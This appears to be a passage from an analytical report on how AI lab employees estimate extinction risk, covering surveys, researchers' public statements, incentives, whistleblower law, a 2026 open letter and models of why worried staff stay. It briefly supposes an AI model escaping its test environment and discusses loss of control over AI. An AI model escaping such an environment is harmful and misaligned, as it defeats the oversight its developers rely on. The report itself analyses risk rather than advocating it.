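A newer survey covers a group that is even more likely to be worried. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was the median answer AI researchers gave to most versions of the extinction question in 2023.

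People who consider the risk negligible rarely build a career on it or get invited to such a summit. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for sharing a particular outlook and then presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that they had selected guests this way and thought it natural for an event about existential risk. Attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power.

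Neither survey shows what lab employees in general believe, and no anonymous survey of current staff's estimates of extinction risk seems to be public. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has invited staff at six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to answer an anonymous survey. The questions cover concerns at work and what stops people from raising them, not probabilities, but the design would suit a question about extinction. AIWI tells respondents that it won't compare or rank companies, so they can't help their employer by flattering it. They can skip any question, including where they work. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about small details that only insiders would know.

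### The statements of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear.

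Several people who still worked at the labs agreed with him in public, though few gave a number.

| Person | Position | Estimate of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | More than 10% within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Said he did not know |
| Samuel Marks | Head of a safety team, Anthropic | None given |
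| Anna Wang | Technical staff, Anthropic | None given |

Hubinger's and Nanda's figures are personal estimates, not company positions. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and Nanda spoke in a video for Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both men gave a minimum, so their estimates could be anywhere from just over 10% to near certainty. They may have chosen 10% because it is a round number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* suggests that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty".

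Marks also said he was speaking for himself, but he described his colleagues too, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He may well know this from conversations, but researchers can badly misjudge what their colleagues think, as the survey of language researchers found. An anonymous survey that recorded seniority could check his claim.

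Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, but Coxon meant the end of this decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's 10% figure covers ten years. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% median that AI researchers gave in 2022 for losing control of AI. That question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the comparison suggests.

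Coxon's claim that senior people soften their views for the press is hard to check, because outsiders hear only what they say in public. Some have been blunt even there. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved AI control well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

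Either man could still be more pessimistic in private. Amodei's answer was also vaguer than the question. The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei talked about things going really badly, which could still leave most people alive.

The discussion of Bensinger's survey includes a rough test of whether people give lower risk estimates in public than in surveys. One researcher compared the survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organisations, and found that the survey's results ranked about fourth highest. That ranking fits the idea, but softening in public can't explain why three earlier anonymous surveys also produced notably lower figures.

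Another participant in that discussion later noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities of advanced AI arriving soon in two conversations with people who seemed likely to dislike high ones. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a senior researcher could understate a figure in an interview without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Reasons to play the risk down

Many lab employees own shares in their company. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an employee owns $5 million in shares, and her public warning would lower the company's value by 0.1%. She would lose $5,000, while shareholders together would lose $2 billion, so her own shares give her only a small reason to keep quiet. She may worry more about how managers and colleagues, who own many of the other shares, would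 react.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival. Zeteo asks whether he and his colleagues will do so when the share sale makes them rich. But no such trade is available, so his offer is hypothetical, like a survey respondent's offer to pay to protect a coastline. Keeping the shares wouldn't show that he was lying, because destroying them would not make AI any safer.

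An employee could lose more from losing their job than from a fall in the share price. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose large future payouts as a result. OpenAI's internal reporting channels also run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against a complaint. Researchers in Palisade's videos say that managers at several labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution.

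Employees who care about safety may also stay silent to keep their influence. For a 2024 report to the US State Department, Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading labs. Many of the staff who raised concerns privately thought they would lose influence over important decisions if they went public (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). This supports Coxon's claim that people say more in private. But Gladstone chose which concerns to publish and didn't measure how common they were.

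The outcomes for earlier whistleblowers give employees mixed signals. AIWI reviewed six people who had made disclosures under their own names. It found that three had founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, one still had the same employer, and another had won in court but can't find work. AIWI also counted 16 cases in the year to February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. They may have stayed anonymous because they expected to be penalised, or because it is easier.

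Contracts have also restricted what staff can say. OpenAI used to make departing employees promise not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. According to The Information, OpenAI drew criticism for this policy in May 2024 and has since dropped it. A former employee's silence before then is therefore weak evidence that she had no concerns.

California's law on the most advanced AI has been in force since the start of 2026. It protects certain whistleblowers, requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels, and bans confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Even some opponents of AI regulation support such protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

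These whistleblower laws may not cover a general estimate of extinction risk. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says that some, such as New York's, cover reports of a "serious and specific" risk to public health or safety, and that the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. An engineer who reports that a particular model escaped from its test environment would probably meet that standard more easily than one who says AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Even where a law applies, it can't easily stop a manager from quietly giving the best projects to someone else.

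### Reasons to play the risk up

Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" because it came weeks before Anthropic's expected share sale. Warning that a product could end the world does suggest that the product is powerful. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control and was not clearly on track to get one, which could deter investors. In the Palisade videos, lab employees insisted that their fears were sincere and not marketing. Their denials don't settle the matter, since people who were using fear as marketing would deny it too.

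People who have left a lab no longer have its products to promote. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks (Fortune, 2026). He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, close to the estimates from Hubinger and Nanda, who still work at labs. So these estimates don't seem to depend on having a company to promote. However, Hinton now has a reputation for warning about AI, and a much lower estimate would be awkward for him too.

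Recruitment could have a larger effect than publicity. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, and this has probably attracted people who were already worried. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood" (quoted in TechSpot). Wang, who came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, called Coxon's concern "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

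In such a group, people may be embarrassed to give a low estimate. A new employee who thinks the risk is 1% could shade the answer to 5% to avoid looking careless, or could actually come to believe 5% after a year of talking with colleagues who say 20%. No public data show how often either happens, or whether worried people are just more likely to apply to Anthropic.

Other critics accept that the staff are sincere but doubt their judgement. The computer scientist Cal Newport suspects that the labs build risky AI agents because Silicon Valley's belief in salvation through technology has influenced their leaders and many employees. If he is right, many high estimates of extinction risk may come from the same few arguments, so a hundred employees who agree may provide little more evidence than ten.

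There is better evidence that staff have reasons to keep quiet than that they exaggerate. OpenAI's contracts and the private complaints to Gladstone are documented, while the charge of fear marketing is mostly suspicion. But the documented evidence is mainly about whether staff speak at all, and it doesn't show that those who do speak understate their estimates, for example by saying 10% when they believe 20%.

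### Signing, resigning and staying

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that AI's abilities might soon grow faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to stop. They also did not estimate how likely a catastrophe was, so someone who put the risk at 0.1% could sign without contradiction.

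*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, which has far more employees than either. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but signing was also easier for them because their chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Almost a quarter of all signatories (267) withheld their names. That is a lot for such a mild letter, and it suggests that some staff see a risk in taking any public position. By September the list had grown to roughly 1,400 signatures, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

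Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Nanda all signed. Six weeks later, only Coxon of the four had resigned. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind in June, said too that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Resignations can be as hard to interpret as decisions to stay. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he warned that the world was "in peril" but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

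In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He and the safety researchers who stay can agree that the danger is grave, but they disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a lab or outside it.

### Does staying show disbelief?

Suppose an employee cares about her pay and about avoiding a catastrophe. Let w be the pay and other benefits she would lose by leaving, L the probability of catastrophe if she leaves, S the probability if she stays, and V the value in dollars that she puts on avoiding it. She does better by staying when

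w + (L − S) × V > 0.

Her estimate of the risk affects her decision only through the difference between L and S. If she thinks the catastrophe is equally likely whatever she does, the difference is zero and she stays for the pay, whether she puts the risk at 20% or 0.1%.

The rows below describe an employee who would lose $500,000 by leaving and who values avoiding a catastrophe at $10 billion, because she cares about other people as well as herself. Each row assumes that her decision changes the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

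| Risk if she stays | Risk if she leaves | Value of the difference | Total including pay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.01% | +$1 million | +$1.5 million | Stay |
| 20% | 19.99% | −$1 million | −$0.5 million | Leave |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | +$1 million | +$1.5 million | Stay |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | −$1 million | −$0.5 million | Leave |

An employee who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% makes the same choices as one who puts it at 0.1%. If one of them stays at the lab, an observer can infer that she probably doesn't think her work does much harm, but not how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

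The estimated level of risk does matter if people think their influence is proportional to it. Suppose one employee puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%, and each believes her work raises whatever risk there is by one part in 2,000. For the first, that is an increase of 0.01 percentage points, which she counts as a $1 million harm, so she should leave. For the second, the harm is only $5,000, so she should stay. Staying is then some evidence of a low estimate. But if both think their work lowers the risk by the same proportion, both should stay, and the one with the 20% estimate has the stronger reason.

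The argument that lab staff who stay must not believe in the risk is therefore reasonable only for people who think their own work makes a catastrophe more likely. It is somewhat persuasive about an engineer who makes models more powerful and calls this dangerous, but not very persuasive about Hubinger or Nanda, whose work is meant to make AI safer. Coxon worked on pretraining and left, which fits this pattern, but Turner worked on safety and also left. A few cases that made the news aren't enough to establish a pattern.

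Even the engineer may believe what she says. On the figures above, she would accept up to 0.005 percentage points of added risk, or one chance in 20,000 of a catastrophe, for $500,000. Many people would find that appalling, but it reflects her values, not her beliefs. If 2,000 colleagues each added that much risk for the same reason, the total risk would rise by ten percentage points.

The same calculation explains how someone can sign the letter and keep working. She would lose her pay either way, but stopping alone would hardly change the risk, while a rule that stopped everyone would reduce it a great deal. In a comment on the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI similarly wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

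Executives have a weaker excuse than engineers, because slowing a whole lab could change the risk much more than one engineer's resignation. Their usual defence is that less careful rivals would go ahead. Coxon described this as the prevailing belief at Anthropic but rejected it, calling acceptance of the race a "hubristic gamble", according to The Washington Times (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which the problem is purely one of coordination. If he is right, one lab could reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

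Self-interest can also easily bias an employee's belief about her own influence. If she holds valuable shares, she can honestly say that the risk is 20% and still persuade herself, on thin evidence, that her presence lowers it. Her influence can also change while her estimate of the risk stays the same. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that it had been getting harder to shape the technology's direction there. Leaving also has effects. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, an audience he could hardly have reached by staying.

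A survey that asks only for the probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much respondents think their own work affects it. Researchers could also ask how the probability would change if the respondent left, her whole team left, or her company paused for a year. People who gave the same estimate might then give very different answers about what to do, and researchers could see whether those with the most to lose were the most confident that staying helps.

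### Acts that depend on the level of risk

To infer someone's risk estimate from her conduct, an observer needs a decision that doesn't affect the risk but whose value depends on whether the catastrophe happens. Saving for retirement is an obvious candidate, because a pension is useless to someone who dies in the catastrophe before drawing it, and paying into one doesn't make AI safer or more dangerous.

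Extinction risk reduces the value of saving by less than one might expect. If an employee puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20%, a dollar she plans to spend after that is worth 80% of what it would be if she saw no risk. If her savings grow by 5% a year, the risk has the same effect as lowering that return to about 2.7%. At Hubinger's minimum of 10%, the equivalent return is 3.9%, and at 0.1% it is almost 5%. Many people save at such returns, so an employee with a full pension account can still believe the risk is 10% or even 20%.

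How much an employee saves is an unclear sign of whether she expects extinction, because other beliefs about AI can also affect saving. An employee who expects AI to take her job may save more, and one who expects it to make everyone rich may save less. Selling company shares is no clearer a sign, because financial advisers tell people not to keep all their wealth in one company. Offering employees a loan that they repay only if the world survives would be a more direct test, though their answers would partly reflect their need for cash.

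There seem to be no public data on lab employees' long-term saving. The closest evidence is weak and concerns the general public. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using chatbots is as compatible with fear of extinction as an engineer's decision to stay at a lab is, because one person asking a chatbot for help with an email hardly changes the risk. SmarterArticles, however, treats the survey results as a puzzle about what such a fear does to people.

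An employer could compare its staff's pension contributions with their survey answers, but it would have to know who gave which answer, and people might then answer less honestly. Even with perfect data, the comparison could identify only the most extreme beliefs. If someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 90%, savings that grow by 5% a year lose about 17% of their expected value to her annually. If she kept paying as much as possible into a pension, her colleagues could reasonably ask whether she believed her own estimate.
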